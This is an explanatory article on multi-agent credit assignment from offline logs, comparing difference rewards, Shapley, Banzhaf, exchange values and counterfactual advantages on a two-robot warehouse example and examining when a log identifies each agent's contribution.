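# Estimating each agent's contribution to a team from recorded data in cooperative multi-agent learning

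## The problem: one team reward, many agents and a fixed record

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and share a single reward. The agents might be warehouse robots, a city's traffic signals or the players on one side of a video game. The reward is based on the team's total, such as crates moved or battles won, and is not broken down by agent. Working out how much each agent contributed to that total is called the multi-agent credit assignment problem.

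With a simulator, one can remove an agent, run the team again and see what changes. A fixed record of past behaviour doesn't allow this. A railway may have years of data on its trains but no simulator accurate enough to replay a Monday morning with one train on a different schedule. It has to estimate each train's contribution from the data it already has, which may not be sufficient.

### The cooperative setting

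The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2026) describes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It has n agents and runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state s, such as the position of every robot and crate. Agent i sees only an observation oᵢ, such as the view from its own camera, and picks an action aᵢ. All the agents choose at the same time, and their choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). (We write a₋ᵢ for everyone's action except agent i's.) The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the team receives a single number, the team reward r = R(s, a).

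An agent's policy πᵢ assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed and done so far. The agents' policies together form the joint policy π. Because each agent acts on its own information, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

The aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of discounted rewards over time: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The value of a joint policy, V, is its expected return. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the team takes joint action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Amato defines both over the agents' histories, since the agents cannot see the state, but the version over states is easier to read and works well enough when the log includes the state. An agent's contribution to the reward can differ from its contribution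 to the return. For example, a robot that clears a blocked aisle adds nothing to the reward at that step but may add a good deal to the return.

Most current methods use centralised training for decentralised execution, in which the learning algorithm may use the true state and every agent's observations and policy, but the trained agents each act only on their own observations. This suits credit assignment, because a function that scores joint actions can guide training and then be discarded. An analyst working from a log has roughly the same information as the learning algorithm, provided that the log includes the shared information. Some logs don't include it. For example, the experiments in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) deliberately leave out the global state.

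### What the log contains

The log is a fixed dataset of what the team did and what reward it received. Offline multi-agent reinforcement learning trains policies from such logs without further interaction with the environment. The review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives cost, safety and logistics as the usual reasons for working this way. In *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024) write that systems such as ride-sharing fleets, train networks and electricity grids may be easy to record in operation even where building a simulator would be very hard. But their own datasets, like nearly all research logs, come from simulators.

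The most detailed logs hold full trajectories, which record each agent's observation and action, the team reward and often the state at every step. One log in the repository that Formanek and colleagues maintain contains 995,829 steps from 18,616 games of a StarCraft battle in which five agents each control one unit.

Other logs contain far less information. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) starts from data that link a group of agents to one collective score. In football, for example, the score is easy to look up, but a given player's contribution is hard to determine. The paper also lists common gaps in such data. Football sides have eleven players, so no match shows what a twelfth would add. Two particular players may never have appeared on the same side. If the data are anonymous, with a new identity number for each player in each match, one player in two matches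 looks like two different people.

Any log depends on how the agents were behaving when it was recorded. The rule they used to choose actions is called the logging policy (or behaviour policy), and several estimators require the probability it gave to each logged action. Researchers usually know this policy because they trained it themselves. For the StarCraft tasks in *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026), the "expert" logs came from agents trained for two million steps with QMIX, a method that builds the team's value from one learned function per agent. In the original set of StarCraft tasks, the "medium" logs came from agents whose training stopped once they passed half the expert's win rate. In the harder second version, where QMIX does not reach very high win rates, "medium" logs are the only kind, and they came from fully trained agents. A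 "replay" log collects what a team did over the course of its training, so the logging policy changes from the early rows to the late ones.

Outside the laboratory, the log may come from a group of people or from software that nobody kept, in which case the analyst has to estimate the logging policy from the log. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, allow for uncertainty in this estimate by using a set of policies consistent with the recorded trajectories.

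Two logs of the same task can have similar returns but differ greatly in how varied their data is. Formanek and colleagues matched two StarCraft logs so that their distributions of returns were almost identical, then counted the distinct pairs of state and joint action in each. 83% of the pairs were distinct in one log and 10% in the other, so nine in ten rows of the second log repeated an earlier row. The same learning algorithm performed very differently on the two. A log's average score is therefore a poor guide to what one can learn from it. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* raises the related concern that many existing datasets come from hand-designed or unchanging policies and can under-represent critical coordination scenarios. Questions about credit are most likely to come up in those scenarios.

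### Two robots and some crates

A small example makes it possible to compare methods on the same numbers. Two robots move crates in a warehouse. Each robot either lifts or waits, both choose at once, and the team reward depends only on the joint action:

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | 10 | 2 |
| Robot 1 waits | 4 | 0 |

The task lasts one step, so the return equals the reward. Both robots can observe everything, and the same joint action always earns the same reward. Each row of the log records the robots' two actions and the team reward, such as "lift, wait, 2" or "lift, lift, 10". The table shows the reward for every joint action, but the log includes only those the robots happened to take.

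### Why credit is hard to work out

Several separate difficulties hide behind the word "credit", and a method that deals with one of them may do nothing for the others.

- The team reward is one number with many possible causes. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the case of an agent that takes a rewarding action while a teammate does something unhelpful: the shared number is the same for both. A reward of 10 fits a split of 5 and 5 as well as it fits 9 and 1.

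- An agent's contribution depends on its teammates. A lift by robot 1 is worth more beside a lifting robot 2 than beside a waiting one, so "the contribution of robot 1" has no definite value until someone specifies what robot 2 is doing.

- Teammates' randomness acts as noise. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, note that when every agent learns from the same team reward, the other agents' random choices drown out its own effect as the team grows. An agent that learns alone cannot even tell a teammate's experiments from chance events in the environment, a point that Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, take from earlier work on a game with two agents and three actions each.

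- Reward often comes long after the actions that earned it. Du and colleagues single out tasks in which the only reward arrives at the end of the episode as poorly understood.

- With a log, some outcomes are simply not there. If both robots lifted on every recorded occasion, the log contains the number 10 and nothing about what either would have achieved alone. Larger teams make this worse, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially: ten robots with two actions each have 1,024 of them.

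The last difficulty differs from the rest because more data from the same logging policy will average out noise but will not include joint actions that the policy never takes.

### What people want credit for

Most researchers want to use credit as a training signal. Without it, agents can develop what Sunehag and colleagues call the "lazy agent" problem. Suppose two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shot. The team scores less on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns not to shoot and ends up doing very little. One remedy is to give each agent a signal closer to its own effect, such as the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what it would have been without that agent.

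An experiment by Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, shows how much the division of reward can matter. They used Overcooked, a game in which two chefs cook and deliver soup, with a layout where a counter separates the chefs and one has to pass ingredients to the other. When only correct deliveries were rewarded, the chefs learned nothing and scored 0.0. Urgun and Gungor then added small rewards for useful intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in the pot. The average return over five training runs was 65.6 when the chefs shared these rewards equally, but 0.4 when only the chef who performed the step received them.

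The team's total reward at each step was the same in both versions. A second comparison, with a reward that the search had selected, gave the same collapse to 0.4, and ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game because the supplying chef received nothing for supplying. The result holds for learners that keep a separate reward for each agent, and the experiment had only two agents. It also did not involve estimating anyone's contribution. The equal split trained the team well without measuring who did what. Credit that trains a team well may therefore be inaccurate, so a high final score alone does not show that a paper's credit is right.

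Other users want to know whom to imitate, or whom to keep on the team. Franzmeyer and colleagues consider a large dataset of human driving in which the only score is the number of incidents in each scene. Imitating everyone would include the bad drivers, while discarding every scene with an incident would also lose the careful drivers in those scenes. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead estimate each agent's effect on the score and imitate only those above a threshold. In their experiments, including StarCraft, this worked better than selecting by the collective score. For this use, the estimates need to put agents in roughly the right order, or at least on the right side of the threshold, and their exact size matters less.

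Credit can also serve as explanation. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, rank the members of trained teams by Shapley value, an agent's contribution averaged over the orders in which the team could assemble. They compute these values by repeatedly running the game with and without each agent, which requires a simulator. The values are averages, which Heuillet and colleagues say cannot explain a single episode or justify a particular action, although people often want that kind of explanation.

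Of the uses for contribution estimates, assigning blame has the most at stake for the agent concerned, or for whoever built it. Triantafyllou and colleagues define the total blame to be shared out as the gap between the expected return of the best possible joint policy and that of the policy the agents followed. Each agent is therefore judged against what it could have done, and may carry blame even if it helped a great deal. They also propose that an agent should not receive more blame merely because the analyst is unsure what its policy was. That requirement would be hard to do without in a disciplinary hearing, though someone who wants a training signal has no reason to insist on it.

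The same question now arises for teams of language models. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) looks for the agent and step behind a team's success or failure to decide whose written skills to revise. For failures, a large benchmark called Who&When Pro labels the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted a controlled error into successful runs and kept only the cases in which the error made the run fail, so they know which agent and step caused each failure.

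Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want investigators to restore the run at the point in question, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. If nobody does this for a particular case, they would accept an estimator already validated against such interventions. Someone who has a log but no way to rerun anything can use only the validated estimator.

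## Choosing which contribution to measure

When both robots lift, the team earns 10. Standard measures give robot 1's contribution as 6, 4, 3 or −2. All four are calculated correctly, but each compares the outcome with a different alternative, such as robot 1 standing idle or another robot taking its place. An analyst therefore has to choose the comparison before looking for an estimator.

### Taking one agent away

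The difference reward is the team reward minus the reward the team would have had if agent i had taken a default action cᵢ, with everyone else's actions unchanged. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it in this form:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Suppose the default action is to wait. If robot 1 had waited while robot 2 lifted, the team would have earned 4 instead of 10, so robot 1's difference reward is 10 − 4 = 6. If only robot 2 had waited, the team would have earned 2, so robot 2's difference reward is 10 − 2 = 8.

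The two difference rewards add up to 14, although the team earned only 10. Robot 1 earns 2 by lifting alone and robot 2 earns 4, so the team earns the remaining 4 only when both lift. The team would lose that remaining 4 without either robot, so both difference rewards include all of it.

When agents duplicate each other's work, the sum of their difference rewards is too low instead. Suppose either of two agents can finish a job alone for a reward of 6, and together they still earn 6. Removing either agent doesn't reduce the reward, so both difference rewards are 0. Those zeros are correct for deciding whether to remove one agent, but removing both would lose the entire 6.

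### Averaging over possible teams

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure whose values always add up to the team's total. It needs a characteristic function v, which gives the value v(C) that each coalition C (any subset of the agents) would achieve. If we treat an absent robot as one that waits, then v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition, v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 4 and v({1, 2}) = 10.

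A robot's Shapley value is the change in the team's value when it joins, averaged over every order in which the robots could join one at a time. Robot 1 adds 2 if it joins first and 10 − 4 = 6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 4. Robot 2 adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 6. The two agents that duplicate each other each add 6 when first and 0 when second, so each gets 3.

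Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2020), in *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions*, give the general formula for a set N of n agents:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out agent i. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is i's marginal contribution to S.

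The usual justification for this formula is a set of four axioms. Each excludes some way of sharing credit that might otherwise look reasonable.

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N), the value of the full team. Difference rewards fail this, since 14 is not 10.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition of the others receive the same credit. This excludes picking one order of arrival and sticking to it, which would give one of the duplicate agents 6 and the other 0.
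- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing. This excludes an equal split of the reward.
- Linearity: if a team's value is the sum of two separate games, an agent's credit is the sum of its credits in the two. This excludes dividing the total equally among all agents that contribute anything, a rule that satisfies the other three axioms.

The robot example shows how the axioms lead to a single answer. The robots' game is the sum of three simpler ones: robot 1 earns 2 whatever robot 2 does, robot 2 earns 4 whatever robot 1 does, and the two earn 4 only if they work together. Robot 2 is a null player in the first game, so robot 1 gets all 2. Likewise, robot 2 gets all 4 in the second. Symmetry and efficiency give each robot 2 in the third. By linearity, each robot's total is the sum of its shares: 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 for robot 1 and 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 for robot 2. Yan and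 colleagues use the fact that any characteristic function can be split this way into one term per group of agents. The Shapley value divides each group's term equally among its members.

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, is also an average of marginal contributions, but every coalition of the other agents gets the same weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

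With two agents, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, because each agent has only two coalitions to join (nobody or the other agent) and both measures weight them one half each. With three agents, the two values can differ. Suppose three agents earn 1 if all of them take part and nothing otherwise. An agent makes a difference only when the other two are already there. It arrives last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. It could join four coalitions (nobody, either teammate alone, or both), which Banzhaf weights equally, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4.

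The three Banzhaf values add up to 3/4 of what the team earned. The Banzhaf value satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency, and the difference between the total and the team's earnings can be large. If 21 agents earn 1 only when all of them work together, each has a Shapley value of 1/21 but a Banzhaf value of about one in a million. Weighting every coalition equally makes sense if each teammate is independently present half the time, as with machines that often disconnect from a network.

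### Credit as a learning signal

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer (2001) treated credit as a design problem. They asked what number each agent should try to maximise so that the team as a whole does well, and they set two requirements for that number.

An agent's signal should rank its actions as the team reward does. Such a signal is "factored", meaning that whenever the teammates' actions are held fixed, changing agent i's action raises its signal exactly when it raises the team reward. The signal should also carry little noise from teammates. Deshmukh and colleagues measure this noise as the signal's variance when the agent's own action is fixed and the teammates' actions vary.

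The team reward meets the first requirement trivially and does badly on the second. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b that may depend on the teammates' actions but not on the agent's own:

Uᵢ(a) = R(a) − b(a₋ᵢ)

Subtracting the baseline b(a₋ᵢ) does not change the ranking of agent i's actions. Compare two actions x and y while the teammates keep to a₋ᵢ. The difference in signal is [R(a₋ᵢ, x) − b(a₋ᵢ)] − [R(a₋ᵢ, y) − b(a₋ᵢ)]. The baseline cancels, leaving R(a₋ᵢ, x) − R(a₋ᵢ, y), the difference in team reward. The difference reward has this form, with R(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) as its baseline, so it ranks actions correctly whatever default cᵢ the designer picks.

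Among all such baselines, the one that removes most noise is the average reward the agent would get by drawing its action again from its own policy. Wolpert and Tumer called the resulting signal the aristocrat utility:

AUᵢ(a) = R(a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) R(a₋ᵢ, a′)

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′. The average is the best choice because, for each combination of teammates' actions, it is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from the rewards the agent could have obtained.

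Suppose each robot decides by flipping a coin. The table shows what robot 1 would receive under three signals.

| Signal for robot 1 | It lifts, and robot 2 lifts / waits | It waits, and robot 2 lifts / waits | Average gain from lifting | Variance due to robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 / 2 | 4 / 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 6 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Aristocrat utility | 3 / 1 | −3 / −1 | 4 | 1 |

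On average, lifting is worth 4 more than waiting under all three, but the noise around that 4 falls from 10 to 2 to 1. The survey *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives a larger example, in which one ordinary person in a large national economy would learn far more from a difference reward than from the economy's total output.

In two early experiments, reported in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent one faulty measuring device and let it decide whether to include the device in a set. The goal was a set whose errors cancelled out. With 100 agents, those that learned from the team reward did worse than a simple greedy search, and those that learned from the aristocrat utility did best. The advantage of the aristocrat utility over greedy search grew with the number of agents, reaching a factor of twenty at 1,000 agents.

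In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents pack one item each, using as few bins as possible overall. With difference rewards, 72% of runs finished within one bin of the best result, compared with none with the team reward. As with the Overcooked chefs, good learning does not show that the credit given to each agent is accurate.

Foerster and colleagues carried the idea over to tasks with many steps by replacing the reward R with the expected return Q:

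Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

This is the counterfactual advantage, which their algorithm COMA computes from a learned critic. For the robots, Q equals R. If each robot decides by coin flip and both lift, robot 1's baseline is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and its advantage is 3. Robot 2's baseline is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and its advantage is 4. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such baselines as still widely used. Its own version averages over the teammates' possible actions rather than holding their actions fixed. For the robots, the same change would lower robot 1's credit from 3 to 2, because the team averages 6 when robot 1 lifts and 4 overall.

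The advantage changes with the agent's policy because its baseline is computed from that policy. If robot 1 lifts nine times in ten, its baseline is 9.4 and it gets 0.6 for the same lift beside the same teammate. If it always lifts, it gets 0. Foerster and colleagues note that earlier methods that learned values from the aristocrat utility had trouble because the policy and the signal each depended on the other. COMA avoids this problem because its baseline adds nothing, on average, to the policy update.

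Because the counterfactual advantage depends on the agent's policy, averaging it over a log also can't show which agents contributed more. An agent's advantages average exactly zero under its own policy, however good or bad the agent is. In the table's last row, for example, 3, 1, −3 and −1 cancel out. Every agent on the team would therefore average zero over the log, apart from sampling error.

### Swapping one agent for another

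An agent's Shapley value is the average change in a coalition's value when the agent joins it, so it is undefined when all teams have the same size, as in football. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose the exchange value for such cases, which is the expected change in team value when agent i replaces a randomly chosen other agent.

Let π be an order of the agents other than i, and let S(m) be the first m of them. Replacing the agent at position m with i changes the value by v(S(m − 1) ∪ {i}) − v(S(m)). The exchange value EVᵢ is the average of this change over all orders and all positions from 1 to n − 1. For two robots, the only comparison is between robot 1 alone and robot 2 alone, so the exchange values are 2 − 4 = −2 for robot 1 and 4 − 2 = +2 for robot 2, and the calculation does not use the 10 that they earn together.

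The exchange value has a simple link to the Shapley value. Write Wₖ for the average value of the coalitions of size k that include agent i, and Xₖ for the average value of those of size k that do not. Then

n × φᵢ = (W₁ − X₀) + (W₂ − X₁) + … + (Wₙ − Xₙ₋₁)

(n − 1) × EVᵢ = (W₁ − X₁) + (W₂ − X₂) + … + (Wₙ₋₁ − Xₙ₋₁)

The two sums contain the same terms, except that the first also has Wₙ, which is v(N), and X₀, which is the value of an empty team and equals 0. So n × φᵢ = (n − 1) × EVᵢ + v(N), which rearranges to

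EVᵢ = n/(n − 1) × (φᵢ − v(N)/n)

For robot 1 this gives 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, as before. The exchange value is the amount by which an agent's Shapley value exceeds an equal share, scaled up, so both measures rank agents in the same order. Exchange values always add up to zero, so a negative one means that the agent is below average for its group, not that it did harm. Even in a group of excellent drivers, some must have negative values unless all are equal. An agent that adds nothing has an exchange value of −v(N)/(n − 1), while its Shapley value is 0.

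The formula assumes that every coalition has a value. When only some team sizes exist, Franzmeyer and colleagues average over only those sizes. For example, suppose three robots always work in pairs, and robots 1 and 2 earn 10, robots 1 and 3 earn 7, and robots 2 and 3 earn 9. Pairs with robot 2 earn 9.5 on average and the pair without it earns 7, so robot 2's exchange value is 2.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for robot 1 and −2 for robot 3. This method doesn't require knowing what a robot would earn alone or what all three would earn together, but the resulting numbers cannot be converted back into Shapley values.

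### What "without the agent" means

Every measure so far depends on what we assume happens instead of the agent's actual action. There are at least four options: the agent is removed, it takes a default action, another agent acts in its place, or it draws a new action from its own policy. The robots' table covers only lifting and waiting, so for removal we also assume that an idle robot gets slightly in the way and that robot 2 would earn 5 if it were alone in the warehouse.

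| "Without robot 1" | Team reward without it | Robot 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| It is not in the warehouse | 5 | 5 |
| It waits | 4 | 6 |
| It does what robot 2 does, and lifts | 10 | 0 |
| It flips a coin again | 7 on average | 3 |

The same choice also changes the Shapley values, because it changes v. If robot 2 earns 5 alone in the warehouse, the Shapley values become 3.5 and 6.5.

Heuillet and colleagues compared three of these options in Harvest, a game in which six agents gather apples and can kill a tree by taking all its apples. An absent agent did nothing, moved at random or copied the action of a randomly chosen teammate. The Shapley values from doing nothing differed from those from random or copied actions by an average of 73.1 reward units, in a game where the whole team earned about 450. The values from random and copied actions differed from each other by only 20.5.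 They attributed the larger difference to mistakes made by the agents taking random or copied actions, such as killing trees, and concluded that doing nothing gave the most faithful values in that setting.

One of their agents wandered about without picking apples, and its Shapley value was close to 0. When they removed it from the game entirely, the team still earned about 450, so for that agent, being idle and being removed had the same effect on the team's reward. The effects can differ for an agent whose body blocks a corridor or draws enemy fire.

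Comparing the team's result with what it would be if the agent were absent is the obvious default, but it is not always best for training. Wolpert and colleagues simulated 100 people, each an agent choosing three of four formats for their music. They tested two baselines for the difference reward: an agent with no format, which is the natural meaning of absence, and an agent with all four, which no agent could choose. Teams did clearly worse with the no-format baseline, even though neither baseline depends on the agent's own action and both rewards therefore rank its actions correctly.

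Foerster and colleagues prefer redrawing the action partly because a default is hard to choose. But according to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), the baseline computed by redrawing measures an agent's contribution accurately assuming the agent has tried each of its actions often enough in the given state. An agent whose actions are continuous, such as steering angles, has infinitely many and cannot try them all.

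### Which measure fits which use

| Measure | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Sum | Two agents that duplicate each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward (default: wait) | 6 | 8 | 14 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3 and 3 |
| Banzhaf value | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3 and 3 |
| Counterfactual advantage (coin flips) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0 and 0 |
| Exchange value | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The difference reward and the counterfactual advantage are the best justified measures for training because both rank an agent's actions in the same order as the team reward. Shapley credit can rank them differently. For example, suppose two robots work in a narrow aisle, and the team reward is 10 if either lifts alone but only 8 if both lift, because they obstruct each other. Robot 1 should wait when robot 2 is lifting, but its Shapley value is (10 − 2)/2 = 4 for lifting and 0 for waiting, because the average includes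 its contribution when robot 2 is absent.

The problem does not arise in convex games, where an agent's marginal contribution never falls as the team grows. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024) builds training algorithms on an extension of convex games to tasks with many steps. Whether a given task is convex is an empirical question, but any task in which agents obstruct each other or duplicate work is not convex.

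The difference reward with real removal is the relevant measure for deciding whether to keep an agent. Heuillet and colleagues caution that an agent's Shapley value is not the drop in reward that would follow if that agent left. The exchange value suits choosing whom to imitate or pick from a large pool, since the realistic alternative to one driver or footballer is another one.

The Shapley value works best when a fixed amount, such as a bonus or a shared saving, has to be divided in full. But it requires more information than the other measures. A difference reward requires one number beyond the reward the team received, whereas exact Shapley values for ten agents require the value of all 1,024 coalitions.

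Many researchers call the Shapley value fair. Wang, for instance, lists four properties that make up "fair credit assignment": efficiency, symmetry, identifying agents that contribute nothing, and reflecting each agent's contribution. Shapley's own aim was narrower. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes the axioms as defining the expected pay-off in a cooperative game.

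Linearity requires credit for one task to fit with credit for another, which can look more like a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. There are two good replies to this objection. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the same formula from efficiency, symmetry and the condition that an agent's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions, which is much easier to defend as fair. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the original axioms need only apply to games that can be built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game in question, not to unrelated tasks.

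Another objection to the Shapley value is that it can give agents less than they could get on their own. Yan and colleagues note that a division of value can be read either as what each member deserves or as a prediction of what members would settle for, given that a group that gets too little could leave and work by itself. A division is in the core if it gives no group a reason to leave. The Shapley value is always in the core in convex games, but the two duplicate agents get 3 each when either could produce 6 alone. No division of 6 would satisfy both, so the problem isn't specific to Shapley's formula. It matters even less for robots, because they can't choose to leave the team.

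In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticize the null-player axiom on practical grounds. They argue that estimates of contribution are often wrong, and that an agent wrongly scored near zero may go a long time without enough reward to learn from. They divide half the team's value equally and the other half by Shapley value, which would give the robots 4.5 and 5.5.

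Ding and colleagues also state that this mixture stays in the core of any convex game, but there is a simple counterexample. If one agent earns 10 with or without a partner who adds nothing, the game is convex, yet the mixture gives the productive agent 7.5, less than it earns alone. The mixture may still be a sensible way to train, but it fails as a measure of contribution because it credits an agent that did nothing.

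The axioms take v as given, and this is the objection that has no complete answer. The axioms determine how to divide the value only after somebody has decided what each coalition is worth, including what counts as absence. Robot 1's share was 4 under one reasonable convention and 3.5 under another, and they give no reason to prefer either. Franzmeyer and colleagues make the related point that somebody has to prescribe the score itself separately. They warn that Shapley and exchange values could be misused in any larger system that judges individuals.

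## Checking whether the record can answer the question

Suppose the two robots acted alike in every row of the log, so that half the rows are "lift, lift, 10" and the other half are "wait, wait, 0". If the robots' abilities were swapped, so that robot 1 would earn 4 by lifting alone and robot 2 would earn 2, the log would be the same. But robot 1's Shapley value would be 6 instead of 4, so no estimator can determine it from the log, even with a million rows.

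A log identifies a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. The simplest way to show that a log doesn't identify a quantity is to find two situations, like the two warehouses, that would produce the same log but differ in that quantity. In the warehouse example, the problem is poor coverage, because the log has no rows in which one robot lifts and the other waits.

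Assumptions can sometimes make up for missing rows, so identification depends on the model as well as the log. Yan and colleagues say that a dataset identifies the true model within a family of models if no other member of the family fits the data equally well. If several models fit equally well, the agents' marginal contributions are not well defined. This is worth checking before choosing an estimator, because most estimators return a number even when the contributions are not well defined.

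### Agents that act together

The simplest model of the robots' reward is additive, with a base amount plus β₁ if robot 1 lifts and β₂ if robot 2 lifts. When the robots always act alike, we can estimate only the sum, β₁ + β₂ = 10, from the log. Every split of that sum fits the log perfectly, even β₁ = −20 and β₂ = 30.

Ridge regression, a common remedy, still gives a single answer. It looks for coefficients that fit the data while keeping the penalty λ(β₁² + β₂²) small, where the analyst chooses λ. For any two numbers that add up to 10,

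β₁² + β₂² = 50 + (β₁ − β₂)²/2

which is smallest when the two are equal. With a small λ, ridge regression therefore returns 5 and 5. It would return the same numbers for the warehouse with the swapped robots, or for one in which robot 2 did all the work. The equal split comes from the arithmetic of the penalty and is not evidence about the robots.

Sports analysts often face this problem, and they disagree about it. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) defends equal ratings for two centre backs who always play together as "intuitively correct". *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (2024) says that when one player always appears with another, it is unclear which deserves more credit. An equal split does no harm if the aim is to predict results while the pair stays together, because any split predicts those equally well. But it doesn't help a club decide which of the two to sell. The symmetry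 axiom doesn't support an equal split either, because it applies to players who would add the same amount to every possible team, and playing together isn't evidence that they would.

More often, agents act together most of the time but not always. Suppose the log has 400 rows, each robot lifts half the time, and the reward varies randomly around the table's values with a standard deviation of 3. We can estimate the difference between the robots' effects from the m rows in which only one of them lifts. Robot 1 lifts in half of these rows, with an expected reward of base + β₁, and robot 2 lifts in the other half, with an expected reward of base + β₂. The difference between the two average rewards estimates β₁ − β₂. Each average comes from m/2 rows and has variance 9/(m/2) = 18/m, so their difference has variance 36/m and standard error 6/√m.

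Rows in which the robots act alike do not help distinguish β₁ from β₂, because exchanging the two would leave the predicted rewards for those rows unchanged. A regression that includes both robots therefore gives the same estimate of β₁ − β₂, and the same standard error, with or without those rows. By the same reasoning, the estimate of β₁ + β₂ depends only on the rows in which the robots act alike.

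| Robots act alike | Rows in which they differ | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (independently) | 200 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 40 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Always | 0 | not identified | 0.30 |

The additive model's best fit gives robot 1 an effect of 4 and robot 2 an effect of 6, so the true difference is 2. This difference is nearly five standard errors if the robots act independently, about two if they act alike 90% of the time, and well under one at 99%. At 90%, estimating the difference as precisely as with independent robots would take 2,000 rows. The estimate of the two effects' sum becomes more precise as the robots act alike more often, so a model can predict the team's reward very well and still be useless for dividing it between them.

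*Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) attributes the large error bounds on ordinary regression ratings of ice hockey players partly to certain pairs of teammates often being on the ice together. Ridge regression narrows the bounds, but it shrinks coefficients most where the data vary least, as *Identifying group contributions in NBA lineups with spectral analysis* (2020) explains. With the robots alike 90% of the time and λ = 20, it would cut the sum of their coefficients from 10 to 9 on average, but the difference from 2 to 1. Tighter estimates from ridge regression may therefore come more from the penalty than from the data.

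With more than two agents, one agent's action may depend on a combination of several others' actions, which pairwise comparisons can miss but a regression of each agent's action on all the others' can detect. If the regression predicts an agent's action perfectly, the additive model cannot separate that agent's effect from the others'. If it explains a share R² of the variation, the standard error of the agent's estimated effect is 1/√(1 − R²) times what it would be if the agents varied independently.

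Well-trained teams are likely to do badly on this check, because good coordination often means acting together. Passing it is enough only for the additive model. When both robots lift, robot 1's difference reward is 10 − 4, where 4 is the team's reward when robot 1 waits and robot 2 lifts. Without a model, the 4 has to come from rows that record that combination. Methods that reweight logged actions by their probabilities also need such rows.

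### Team sizes

If a waiting robot counts as absent, the robots' log can contain teams of zero, one and two. Other logs contain teams of only one size, such as the eleven-player teams in football. The team sizes in a log limit which contributions we can identify from it.

Yan and colleagues work this out using the split described earlier, in which a team's value is the sum of one term for every group of agents inside it, single agents included. Suppose there are n agents and the true value has no terms for groups larger than k. They prove two results:

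- If the log includes every team of at least k different sizes, all between k and n − 1, it identifies every term.
- If the log includes fewer than k sizes, there are cases in which it does not.

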